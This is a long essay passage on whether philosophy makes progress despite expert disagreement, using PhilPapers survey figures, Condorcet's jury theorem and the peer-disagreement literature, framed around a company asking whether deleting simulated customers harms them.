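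Most of what philosophers agree on is narrower. Chalmers once ran an informal internet survey asking for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as successful. The great majority of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was the organ-donation case, in which a surgeon could save several patients by cutting up a healthy person. It counts against simple versions of utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. But some utilitarians now hold that people should usually follow ordinary moral rules, because doing so works out better than calculating case by case. The argument ruled out a crude version of utilitarianism, but the main dispute continued over a more careful one.

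Philosophers also agree on many conditional claims about what follows if a given view is true. For instance, if functionalism is right about the mind, a program of the right kind could feel distress. A philosopher can accept this claim while thinking functionalism is absurd. Such claims help the company's managers see which disputed theory their decision depends on.

Chalmers says that philosophers may come to understand a question better even when they reach no new agreement on it. They may find new positions or see more clearly what each position commits its supporters to. After Gettier, for example, philosophers understood much better how a belief can be true by luck and so not count as knowledge, but they still did not agree on what knowledge is.

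### Successor problems and other fields

Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher of mind, thinks pessimists about philosophical progress are wrong. As Dellsén and colleagues summarise his view, philosophers have reached considerable agreement about many of the big questions of the past. We overlook this because a successor replaces each solved problem, often under the same name. For example, there have been several mind-body problems, and philosophers agree on how to solve at least some of them. A reader who sees "the mind-body problem" in books from 1700 and 2020 may wrongly conclude that philosophers made no progress in between.

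The debate about knowledge fits this description well. Most philosophers have concluded that knowledge is not justified true belief, and Stoljar would be right to count that question as solved. The successor question is what knowledge is instead, and both debates go under the title "What is knowledge?".

But this way of counting may be too generous. If we divide the questions finely enough, we can describe almost any failure as a solved problem followed by a new one. Someone who asked in 1962 what knowledge is wanted to learn more than that one theory was wrong, and would still not have an answer. To respond to Chalmers, an optimist needs cases in which philosophers now agree on the answer to the question people originally cared about.

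Herman Cappelen, another optimist, doubts that philosophers disagree as widely as people suppose. He and Stoljar both suspect that the PhilPapers figures do not represent the field fairly. They have a point, since a survey of live controversies will miss many things that philosophers no longer argue about. Yet even their best-known success did badly when the survey asked about it.

Cappelen also claims that economists agree no more about the big questions of economics than philosophers do about theirs, which suggests that philosophers may not be unusually bad at their job. This claim is consistent with Chalmers's view, since he compares philosophy only with the hard sciences and suspects that the social sciences have converged less. Physicists disagree too. Dellsén and colleagues cite a study in which astrophysicists judged, on average, that there was "some" disagreement about cosmic rays,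 on a scale from none to a great deal.

### Whether progress needs agreement

Most optimists accept that widespread disagreement would be bad for progress and try to show that there is less of it. Dellsén and colleagues question that assumption and examine two arguments for it.

According to the first argument, experts who disagree widely are not justified in believing their own answers, and without justified answers they make no progress. Dellsén and colleagues mostly challenge the second step, that progress requires justified answers. They imagine a young science whose earlier theories have all failed. That record gives its researchers a reason to doubt their latest theory too, but if the theory is correct, finding it was surely progress.

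Dellsén and colleagues dispute the other argument, that a divided field has not advanced because it has no collective answer. Suppose a field has a collective answer once 80% of its experts agree. If the share who accept a true theory rises from 75% to 85%, the field gains a collective answer, but a rise from 65% to 75% leaves it without one. They see no reason to count only the first change as progress, since the same proportion of experts has come to accept the truth in both cases.

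One proposal is to measure progress by how close experts' answers are to the truth on average. Suppose all philosophers once accepted the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge, and that it scores 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the whole truth. If half of them move to an analysis that scores 0.8, the average rises to 0.65. The field has moved closer to the truth even though it has gone from complete agreement to an even split. The scores are invented, but if the old analysis is false, something like this may have happened after Gettier's counterexamples.

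They offer a second account, on which philosophy progresses when published work gives people the means to understand something better. Suppose the true theory of ethics were rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by the results of people adopting a rule that allows it. A clear published defence of that theory would then be progress even if no ethicist believed it.

These accounts show that philosophers can disagree and still make progress. But Dellsén and colleagues accept that disagreement can leave us unable to tell which developments are progress, which seriously limits anyone who wants to use the results. If a library contains the true theory of ethics alongside twenty false ones, the company gains little from it unless somebody can tell the managers which book to read. Chalmers similarly says that a community of experts needs some agreement before it can collectively know an answer,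 even if a few members already know it.

Other writers doubt that we should even hope for agreement. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two very large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions. They might all think that morality is about maximising pleasure, and argue only about the details. In the other, every consensus soon falls apart. Helton finds it obvious that the first community has gone wrong somewhere, while the second might be ideal.

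This reaction might come from imagining that somebody is suppressing dissent, but Helton says she still has it when she supposes that everyone is free to speak. She concedes that some philosophers don't share it, but argues that even they should find it hard to picture so many people reaching lasting agreement through good reasons, however skilfully those people used today's methods. Better tools have often made philosophers disagree more. For example, when philosophers began to ask what a theory of truth is for, some concluded that several such theories are correct, which added another position to the debate.

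Helton concludes that either convergence on the core questions is a sign of a defect, at least in some areas of philosophy, or our methods are so crude that they could never produce philosophical knowledge. Neither possibility is much help to someone who needs an answer. If convergence is a defect, then by her account philosophers cannot collectively know the one true answer to such a question. If our methods are that crude, philosophical competence is even weaker than most pessimists claim.

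The case for the first option seems weak on questions of value. Nearly all philosophers now accept that people are equal in some basic moral sense, and this agreement doesn't make them seem worse at philosophy than their predecessors, who were divided. It also wouldn't be a bad sign if the remaining philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief changed their minds, though Helton could reply that the definition of knowledge is not a core question.

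In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) gives a different reason not to value agreement, which is that it might not be evidence of the truth. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence only when the people who agree are competent enough.

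Smith thinks philosophers are probably independent enough, since they influence each other through arguments and seldom just copy a leader's opinion. But she doubts we can assume they are competent. People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already believe, and studies suggest that intelligence does not protect them from this. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two made-up studies about whether it deters murder, and each group was more impressed by the study that supported its view. The participants were not professional philosophers, so philosophical training might still help. But Smith's argument requires only that we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance on a given question.

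If she is right, any good reason to reject the justified-true-belief analysis must come from cases like the stopped clock, not from the fact that most philosophers reject it. Her argument also makes Chalmers's measure harder to use, because growing agreement would not by itself show that philosophers were getting closer to the truth.

### Understanding without an answer

Philosophers are generally more optimistic about progress than Dietrich. Only 3.8% of respondents to the 2020 survey saw no philosophical progress, and most of the others were divided between a little and a lot. The survey did not define "a lot", and people who have given their careers to a subject may be generous in judging its progress. More respondents saw a lot of philosophical knowledge than a lot of progress. This fits what Chalmers says about smaller questions, since people can know the answers to many of these without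 knowing the answers to the large ones.

The survey also asked what the most important aim of philosophy is, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Understanding came first with 55.8%, ahead of truth or knowledge with 42.2%. *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy* points out that the usual argument from disagreement to pessimism assumes that the main goal is to find true answers to the big questions. If the main goal is understanding, philosophers may be doing well. Chalmers values understanding too, but he suspects that some philosophers settle for it because answers are so hard to get.

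Understanding is useful to the company but not enough. Two arguments that philosophers suggested in Chalmers's internet survey bear directly on its simulated customers. The first is that pain is not just a way of behaving, because a perfect actor could show every outward sign of pain without feeling any. The second is that pain is not simply a type of brain state, because the same mental state could occur in very different physical materials. If both are sound, the managers can't conclude from the customers' distressed behavior that they suffer, or from their lack of neurons that they don't.

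Ruling out those two shortcuts takes skill and is some evidence that philosophers can tell good arguments from bad ones. Competence also includes reaching correct answers, and the evidence that philosophers do this is much weaker. After talking to philosophers, the managers would understand their problem far better but still not know whether deleting ten million customers harms anyone.

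## How much error the disagreement implies

When philosophers give incompatible answers to a question, at most one group of them can be right. Survey results can therefore be used to calculate an upper limit on the profession's accuracy. This makes it possible to support the second premise of the argument, that many philosophers hold wrong answers to value questions, without deciding which answers are correct, though it still requires some assumptions about the questions.

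### Two lower limits on error

Suppose exactly one of several answers to a question is correct, and nobody can hold two at once. Then the share of philosophers who are right is at most the share who chose the most popular answer. This is true even if we don't know which answer is correct, because no answer has more supporters than the most popular one.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 25.0% of respondents endorsed virtue ethics alone, more than endorsed only consequentialism or only deontology, so at most a quarter can hold the correct single theory. About a third of respondents combined theories, proposed another view or took no side, so not all of the other 75% are necessarily wrong. Of the 1,152 who chose exactly one theory, 436 (37.8%) chose virtue ethics. If one of the three theories is correct, at least 62.2% of this group are wrong. Random choice would pick the correct theory a third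 of the time, so these philosophers did slightly better than chance if virtue ethics is correct, and slightly worse if consequentialism or deontology is.

A second limit uses only how often philosophers disagree. Let D be the chance that two philosophers picked at random give different answers, and let e be the average error rate. Whenever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of that is at most 2e, the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. So D ≤ 2e, and the average error rate is at least D/2.

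The same reasoning applies to computer programs that sort items into categories. A proof in *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) splits D/2 into the chance that the first program is wrong and the second right, plus half the chance that both give different wrong answers. This limit therefore leaves out cases where both programs make the same mistake.

The table applies both limits to four questions from the 2020 survey. It covers only respondents who chose one of the listed answers, and the figures for eating animals are approximate because a few people chose more than one.

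| Question | Most popular answer (%) | Minimum error (%) | Half the chance that two disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 70.4 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Well-being | objective list 66.4 | 33.6 | 25.0 |
| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible 51.7 | 48.3 | 30.6 |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.8 | 62.2 | 33.2 |

The limit based on disagreement is never the higher of the two, because it uses less information, but it helps when nobody has a full list of the answers. If the company's managers consult two advisers who disagree on 40% of the questions, they know that the advisers are wrong at least 20% of the time on average, even if the managers can't assess a single answer. Agreement doesn't rule out error, though, because two advisers who always agree could always be wrong.

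### Four questions at once

The limit is much lower for being right about several questions at once. At most 25.0% of all respondents can be right about all four questions in the table, because no more than that can be right about normative ethics. Reaching 25.0% would require everyone who favours virtue ethics alone to also hold the most popular view on the other three questions.

If people's answers to one question were unrelated to their answers to the others, the limit would be the product of the largest shares among all respondents, in the order of the table: 0.621 × 0.499 × 0.480 × 0.250 = 0.037, or about 4%. The real limit is probably nearer 4% than 25%, since most answers in the survey were only weakly correlated. Both figures assume that the most popular answer to every question is correct. If the least popular of the listed answers were correct every time, only about one respondent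 in a thousand, or two people in the whole survey, would be right on all four.

The company may not need all four answers. A short life full of distress is bad according to hedonism, desire theories and most objective-list theories, so a mistake about well-being might not change what the managers do. A mistake about whether the simulated customers matter at all probably would, yet both mistakes count equally in the percentages.

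### Answers that the limits misjudge

Both limits assume that exactly one of the listed answers is correct. In normative ethics, some respondents combined theories, and another 31 wrote in pluralism, roughly the view that there are several basic moral principles and none underlies all the others. If some mixture is correct, all 1,152 people who chose a single theory are, strictly speaking, wrong. But many of them may be right about part of morality, and it would be misleading to count a deontologist who understands promises perfectly as simply mistaken.

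If a question has no correct answer, the survey says nothing about error on it. This possibility is most serious in ethics, though it takes more than the falsity of moral realism to establish it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out that people might construct moral facts together. A later vote could then get those facts right or wrong, much as a court can misread a law that people made. (This is Franz Dietrich, not Eric Dietrich, who denies that philosophy makes progress.)

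Some wrong answers are also much closer to the truth than others. Suppose it is wrong to eat animals or animal products. Only 18.4% of respondents gave that answer, but another 26.5% ruled out eating animals but allowed animal products. If we give the second group half a mark, the average score rises from 18% to about 32%. Partial marks would help less in normative ethics, because it is unclear whether consequentialism or virtue ethics is closer to deontology.

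Broad labels, by contrast, may make philosophers look more accurate than they are. At most 62.1% of respondents can be right about whether moral realism is true, but at most 31.6% can be right about the more detailed question of what morality is. All of them could also be wrong, because the correct theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether a majority is evidence

The limits do not show whether the largest group is right. Moral realism had 1,067 supporters and anti-realism 449. The jury theorem behind Smith's doubts about agreement, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, gives conditions under which we could infer from this majority that realism is probably true.

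The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as an odd-numbered group grows, because the share of correct votes tends to be closer to p in a larger group. For n voters, this probability is the sum of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h) over every number h greater than n/2, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters from n.

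Voters don't all have to be equally accurate. Smith notes that an average probability of being right above one half is enough for the majority's reliability to approach certainty. But she warns that *competence* in the theorem means only accuracy, not skill in argument.

We can't tell from the survey whether the voters meet the condition on moral realism. If realism is true, 70.4% of those who took a side were right, as we would expect from a group with p around 0.70. If realism is false, 29.6% were right, as we would expect from a group with p around 0.30. The formula gives the same probability of a 1,067 to 449 split in both cases, so the result can't help us decide whether realism is true and philosophers are reliable about it, or realism is false and they are unreliable about it.

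Any support the survey gives realism depends on what one already believed about philosophers' competence. Suppose someone starts with even odds on realism and thinks philosophers are three times as likely to be 70% reliable on such a question as to be 30% reliable. After seeing the survey, this person should be 75% confident in realism. Someone who thinks the two levels of reliability are equally likely should stay at 50%, however large the survey is.

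Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that voters must do better than chance whichever answer is true. A judge who convicts 70% of defendants regardless of the evidence is right about 70% of the guilty but only 30% of the innocent. Philosophers might be like this judge if ordinary moral language inclines about 70% of them to realism whether or not there are moral facts. They would then look reliable if realism were true, but they would be no better than the judge at detecting the truth.

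The condition is less demanding when a question has more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove that the correct answer is the one most likely to win the most votes if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. They calculate that if each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option out of three, and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the others, the correct option wins the most votes 41% of the time with 11 voters and 96.5% of the time with 1,001.

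If those who chose a single ethical theory were voters of this kind, they would meet the condition only if virtue ethics were true, because only then would the correct theory have been the most likely choice. Supporters of any other theory could have said the same if theirs had led. The lead also depends on which philosophers take part. In the narrower 2009 survey, deontology came first with 25.9% and virtue ethics last of the three with 18.2%, so at least one survey's leading theory must be wrong.

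### Votes with a common cause

Even if philosophers do better than chance, the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on their independence. If they are independent and we start with even odds, each vote for realism multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Realism led by 618 votes, so with p at 0.6, the odds in its favour would be 1.5⁶¹⁸ (a 109-digit number) to one, which is far more confidence in moral realism than a survey can justify.

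Smith argues that philosophers seldom just copy a leader, because journals want original work and a philosopher therefore gains little by repeating a famous colleague's opinion. She also cites a result by the political philosopher David Estlund that the theorem can still hold when voters follow opinion leaders to some extent, which has an effect like reducing the number of voters.

Votes can also be correlated when nobody copies anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe how shared evidence, concepts and methods make voters more likely to be right or wrong together. Suppose that nearly every philosopher of mind learned about machine consciousness from the Chinese room, and that the example brings out an intuition that is unreliable for very complex programs. Hundreds of them could then reach the same mistaken view of the company's customers without discussing it. Smith agrees that misleading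 evidence can make a whole group less competent, but she sees no special reason to think that philosophers' evidence is badly misleading.

Smaller influences can also shift survey results. A commenter on the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* imagines a faculty email thread about Newcomb's problem that persuades several philosophers of sexuality to take both boxes. Few people in that speciality know the problem, and the results leave out those who don't, so one thread could noticeably change the group's figure.

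A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when votes are correlated. If every pair of voters has the same correlation c, then n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 1,516 voters and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten independent votes. A 7 to 3 split among ten independent voters with p at 0.6 gives odds of about five to one in favor of the majority's answer, which is useful but limited evidence. The real correlation among philosophers is unknown.

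More votes can't make up for bad evidence that everyone shares. Suppose the arguments available to philosophers point toward the truth on 80% of questions and mislead on the other 20%. Each philosopher has a 70% chance of being right when the arguments are good and a 30% chance when they are misleading. The average philosopher is then right 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right about 80% of the time, because most philosophers are right when the arguments are good and wrong when they are misleading. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

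In this example, the votes are independent once we know whether the arguments are misleading. But if the arguments are misleading, each voter is worse than chance, so the theorem's competence condition fails. Dietrich (2008) argues that this problem is general, because some ways of defining the probabilities justify assuming independence and others justify assuming competence, but none justifies both.

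Philosophers who share their sources in discussion each gain information, which may make them individually more reliable. But they also come to rely on the same sources, so their agreement afterward is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

### One philosopher, the profession or a school

The company could ask a philosopher chosen at random, follow the majority, or hire advisers from one school of thought. These methods may differ greatly in reliability. In the example of the misleading arguments, a random philosopher is right 62% of the time and the majority is right 80% of the time. But when most individuals do worse than chance and their errors are independent, the majority does worse than the average member.

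Jason Brennan's *Scepticism about Philosophy* considers an individual agnostic who wants true beliefs but is equally keen to avoid false ones. Brennan argues that this person has no good reason to pursue philosophy, because widespread disagreement shows that it will more likely than not lead to false belief. The survey supports him on normative ethics, because if one of the three theories is correct, most people who chose a single theory must be wrong. On the other three questions in the table, the minimum error is below half, so most of those who chose an answer could be right. Brennan's argument would be stronger if it relied on detailed questions, such as what kind of fact a moral fact is, where no answer has majority support.

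*Unreliable Philosophy* (2012), a blog post responding to Brennan, argues that an agnostic can spread their confidence across the competing theories and still remove inconsistencies and come to understand the issues better, which probably does at least slightly more good than harm. That seems plausible. The limits on philosophers' accuracy don't count against it, because they don't show how often the same people would have been wrong if they had never studied philosophy.

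The post also suggests that philosophy as a whole may be the wrong thing to assess. One group of philosophers might start from the right assumptions and reason from them very reliably, even though the profession's average is poor and there is no neutral way to identify the group. The survey can't rule this out. If consequentialism is correct, all 373 people who chose only that view are right about normative ethics, but that doesn't show that their methods would work on another question.

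An outsider might look for the specialists best placed to judge. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, another blog post, argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts on God, and 69.5% of them accept or lean toward theism, while 66.9% of all respondents accept or lean toward atheism. If both groups were large, independent and better than chance, such opposite majorities would be extremely unlikely. At least one group fails these conditions, but the percentages don't show which.

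People often judge which group is competent by whether they agree with it. The commenter on Newcomb's problem, who favours taking one box, thinks people in several specialities are clever or healthy enough to partly see through the arguments for taking two. A two-boxer could conclude in the same way that only decision theorists understand the problem. The managers would do much the same if they hired a panel of functionalists because functionalism seemed right to them. The panel might serve them very well if functionalism is true, but they would have taken a side on whether a program can suffer before asking anyone.

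## Whether a philosopher can know she is on the right side

If functionalism is true, a third of the respondents to the 2020 survey favour the right theory of consciousness. Despite the limits on philosophers' accuracy, some philosophers could be right on any given question, and some of those may have reached the answer by excellent reasoning. But a functionalist who advises the company knows that equally clever and well-read dualists have studied the same arguments and rejected her view. Philosophers disagree about how much this should lower her confidence.

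### Splitting the difference

An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and as able as oneself on the disputed question. *Conciliationism* is the view that people who learn that a peer disagrees with them should usually move their confidence substantially toward the peer's.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports this view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends each work out an equal share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is especially tired tonight or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

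A calculation supports him. Suppose each friend is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Both are wrong 0.25% of the time. Once they know that they disagree, each answer has a 4.75/9.75, or about 49%, chance of being right, so it is no longer reasonable for either friend to be 95% confident.

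Christensen adds that people should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The first friend can't say, "It's $43, so you must have slipped." She could point out that he has had three more glasses of wine than she has. She could also keep her answer if he had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, because checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic and she has no reason to think he made that check.

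In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the *equal weight view*, that a peer's conclusions deserve the same weight as one's own. Otherwise, he argues, people could reasonably come to think themselves better than an adviser just by noting cases where they disagree. For example, a woman who had worked out the same hundred bills as a friend could mark him wrong whenever his answer differed from hers, and conclude that he was bad at arithmetic without checking any of the answers on a calculator.

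### Reasons to stand firm

On a *steadfast* view, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her belief when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2006) defends such a view. He imagines one student of Newcomb's problem in a world where opinion is evenly divided, and another in a world where everyone happens to favour taking one box. Both know the same arguments. Kelly doubts that they should believe different things, since the second student can easily imagine able people who would take both boxes.

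Christensen replies that actual disagreement gives us evidence that possible disagreement does not. We always knew that we might have made a mistake, but a peer's dissent makes it more likely that we did. If only the arguments mattered, a diner who calculated a $43 share of the bill could ignore 17 arithmetic experts who all got $45. Christensen also describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such tasks wrong. She should ask someone to check the dose, even if she is in the other 1% and her answer is correct.

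Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, proposes the *total evidence view*, on which what peers should believe depends on both the original evidence and their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports only 20% confidence that a program can suffer. One philosopher judges it correctly and arrives at 20%, while her peer arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, however bad the reasoning behind the 80% was. Kelly objects that this ignores which philosopher judged the evidence well. If the evidence still counts, both should normally end up below 50%.

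The total evidence view seems right about what the evidence supports, but it gives the two philosophers little practical help, because each thinks she judged the evidence correctly. The one who arrived at 80% can appeal to the view just as sincerely as the other to justify staying above 50%.

### The sceptical argument

*Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (Beebee 2018) uses the term "philosophical scepticism" for the view that philosophers lack knowledge of much of what they assert on substantive questions, and could not acquire it. The argument from disagreement for this view runs roughly as follows.

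1. On most central questions, a philosopher knows that many of her peers reject her answer.
2. She has no reason, apart from the arguments in dispute, to think that they are more likely to be wrong than she is.
3. Someone in that position should suspend judgement.
4. Nobody knows the answer to a question on which she ought to suspend judgement.
5. So philosophers do not know the answers to most central questions.

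The surveys support premise 1, and Beebee calls what they found "systematic peer disagreement," a phrase borrowed from Sanford Goldberg. Frances's *Philosophical Renegades* considers a harder case, in which people disagree with their superiors. Some expert philosophers hold that there are no baseballs or that nothing is morally wrong, so even someone with ordinary opinions may be contradicting people who know the arguments better. Frances's *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* argues that most philosophers have irrational philosophical beliefs, because they hold controversial views while admitting that they are no better than their colleagues at finding the truth.

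In *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, Kornblith defends premise 2 using his own career as an example. He has long argued for externalism, roughly the view that facts a person is unaware of, such as how reliable her eyesight is, can help justify her beliefs. He can't honestly say that his internalist opponents are less clever or less informed, or have thought about the question for less time. He could discount their opinions if he learned that kidnappers had forced many of them to defend internalism at gunpoint, but he has no such evidence.

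Premise 3 has more drastic effects in philosophy than at the restaurant. The diners can redo the sum and agree within a minute, whereas Kornblith and his opponents have checked their arguments for years. Kornblith thinks they should suspend judgement whether or not philosophers are reliable. If philosophers are reliable, their opinions are good evidence, and a close split leaves the question open. If they are unreliable, a philosopher has no reason to trust her own opinion either. He reluctantly concludes that most of his philosophical beliefs are unjustified. On the usual view of knowledge (premise 4), this means they are not knowledge.

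Beebee gives a reason to expect such disputes to last. In a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis, Argle holds that holes are material objects, and Bargle objects that this offends common sense. They agree that Argle's theory is simple and has an odd consequence, but disagree about whether its simplicity outweighs that consequence. Neither has any reason to think his way of weighing the two is more likely to lead to the truth. Ethicists are often in the same position. A consequentialist may accept pushing the man off the footbridge to keep her theory simple, while a deontologist thinks simplicity doesn't justify accepting that.

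Kornblith exempts formal subjects such as logic, probability and decision theory. Experts in these subjects have a record of disagreeing at first and converging after long study, so he treats their agreement as evidence of truth. Agreement about the proper width of lapels changes every few years, so it isn't such evidence. He relies on Kelly's report that opinion on Newcomb's problem had moved toward taking both boxes, and calls this an emerging consensus. The surveys show such a consensus only among decision theorists.

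Jason Brennan's case against pursuing philosophy, in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, doesn't depend on premise 3. His agnostic outsider can accept his argument even if some philosophers are entitled to their beliefs, because she has no reason to expect she would end up among those who are right. The company's managers are in much the same position.

### Whether opponents are peers

Elga accepts that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own, but denies that this leads to general scepticism. As Kornblith reports the argument, Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. The diners in the restaurant case know that they are equally good at arithmetic because they agree about almost every other sum. Ann and Beth have no such record of agreement on morality, so Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer and need not give up her view.

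Kornblith replies by introducing Zena, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with both friends, Ann and Beth, about nearly every moral question. They can dismiss Zena's opinions because they agree with her on almost no moral question that could give them reason to think her reliable. But their own dispute troubles them because they respect each other's judgement on many other moral matters.

The survey data mostly support Kornblith. Philosophers with rival theories often agree about cases such as early abortion, and their answers to different questions are only weakly related, so two philosophers who disagree about consequentialism may agree about much else. Elga's reply works better for disputes between theists and naturalists, who tend to disagree on many questions at once.

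Agreement on easy questions may still be a poor guide to who is reliable on hard ones. Philosophers may seldom be able to tell that an opponent is their equal, as the subtitle of *Disagreement* (2012), *A Good Peer Is Hard to Find*, suggests. But this uncertainty helps the functionalist only a little. To keep her full confidence, she needs some reason to think her opponents are worse judges than she is, and not knowing how good they are does not give her one.

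Peter van Inwagen, the metaphysician who suspects that people are not clever enough for the big questions, thinks he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that equally able opponents lack. Christensen objects that van Inwagen has no evidence of this insight apart from the disagreement itself. Van Inwagen's opponents could claim such an insight on the same grounds.

### Dissenters who learned from one another

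A philosopher might also give less weight to the number of her opponents, since opinions with a common cause are weaker evidence than independent ones. If 16 of the 17 diners who got $45 had copied the other one, all 17 would count as one opponent. Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, accordingly states the problem that many dissenters pose for steadfast views in terms of *independent* peers.

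Philosophers' opinions do seem to cluster. In the draft paper *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Ross describes research communities whose members share methods and major assumptions and can therefore build on one another's results. Effective altruists in moral philosophy, for example, often use decision theory to work out which policies do most for everyone's welfare. If a hundred of them endorse the same conclusion, much of their agreement may come from assumptions they already shared.

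Whether philosophers form their views independently can matter to someone in a minority. If philosophers were reliable and fully independent, virtue ethics' lead in the 2020 survey would make it very unlikely that consequentialism was correct. If each of the three schools counted as one voice, a consequentialist with no other evidence could give her theory a one in three chance. She still couldn't be confident in it, because she has to discount her allies' agreement for the same reason as her opponents'.

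### Rational people who disagree

In the 2020 survey, 70.2% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, premise 3 seems too strict. A functionalist and a dualist could each call the other's view reasonable and still keep her own.

Christensen tests this attitude with an example of two doctors treating a gravely ill patient. One has 65% confidence in diagnosis A and 35% in B, because A is simpler. The other has the reverse confidences, because B fits the data slightly better. The treatment for A is excruciating, and each treatment is much more likely to save the patient if its diagnosis is correct. It would be wrong for the first doctor to say that her colleague's opinion has just as much rational support, but that she will order the painful treatment because her own opinion happens to favour A.

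Christensen then asks whether the colleague's way of weighing simplicity against fit generally leads to beliefs as accurate as the first doctor's. If it does, she has no reason to expect her own diagnosis to be the more accurate one this time. If it does not, it is hard to see why she should call her colleague's way of weighing equally rational. Christensen also points out that even if the evidence permits a range of opinions, a large disagreement suggests that at least one of the two opinions falls outside that range.

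A dualist and a functionalist may also both be rational, but that gives the company's managers no reason to act on one answer rather than the other.

### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Conciliationism is a disputed philosophical view. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believes the equal weight view should become less confident in it on learning that peers reject it. Tamás Paár objects similarly to the whole sceptical argument. That we should suspend judgement on every philosophical question is a contested philosophical position, so he thinks the argument refutes itself if it succeeds.

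Bogardus (2009) defends the equal weight view by distinguishing between what we learn from reports and what we know by direct acquaintance, and uses the same distinction to answer the charge that the view defeats itself. A conciliationist might then say that she can simply see that the view is true. But an example from Christensen makes this hard to accept. Two people with extraordinary mathematical gifts can usually just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. One day, one of them seems to see that a number is prime and the other seems to see that it isn't, and both experiences feel equally convincing even though one is wrong.

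Christensen accepts the consequence. He writes that if half the peers who read his paper carefully were unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to blame them for it, he should be less confident of its conclusions. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he says he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, though he suspects he is still slightly more confident than it allows. His position is not contradictory, because a view can be true even if the people who consider it should hold it only tentatively.

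Doubts about conciliationism also don't restore a philosopher's original confidence. Suppose a functionalist would be 90% confident if she could ignore her opponents, and 50% if she had to give them equal weight. If she thinks each policy has an even chance of being right and averages the two figures, she ends up at 70%. Averaging may not be the ideal method, but any plausible method would leave her less than 90% confident.

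Brennan suggests that all philosophy might be unreliable except the part that argues against philosophy. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and his opponents could claim the same exemption for their own favourite theory. He is more persuasive when he says in *Scepticism about Philosophy* that it would be embarrassing if the best defence of philosophy were that arguments against it refute themselves. Even if an outsider also suspends judgement on Brennan's argument, she still has no reason to think philosophers would give her the right answer.

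### Defending a view without believing it

According to Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief*, the sceptical argument seems to make philosophers irrational if they believe their controversial views and insincere if they don't. He proposes that they reach their views by *insulated* reasoning, which sets aside worries such as disagreement while they investigate a question. The diner could do the same by redoing the sum without considering her friend's answer. She can sincerely report that she still gets $43, even if she wouldn't bet much on it.

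Such reports are useful to other people because, if every philosopher first adjusted her view to match her colleagues', a survey would tell us little about how each of them judged the arguments. Some respondents may already answer in Barnett's way, since those who only leaned toward a theory may have been reporting which theory the arguments seemed to support.

Beebee's view, *equilibrism*, is that philosophers should stop seeking knowledge and instead look for what David Lewis called equilibria, sets of opinions that fit together and can withstand examination. They could then develop dualism and functionalism as well as possible without settling which is true. As evidence, she cites the attention philosophers have given to one of Lewis's own theories, for which he presented no argument. That attention is hard to explain if they cared only about knowledge.

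Beebee's equilibrism may not remove the difficulty. According to *Philosophical equilibrism, rationality, and the commitment challenge* (2018), disagreement challenges philosophers' commitment to their theories in three ways, and equilibrism answers only one of them. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu (2024) worries about incentives, since academics, like journalists, are under pressure to publish. If scholars needn't believe what they write, readers may find it harder to tell a serious proposal from one written just to get published.

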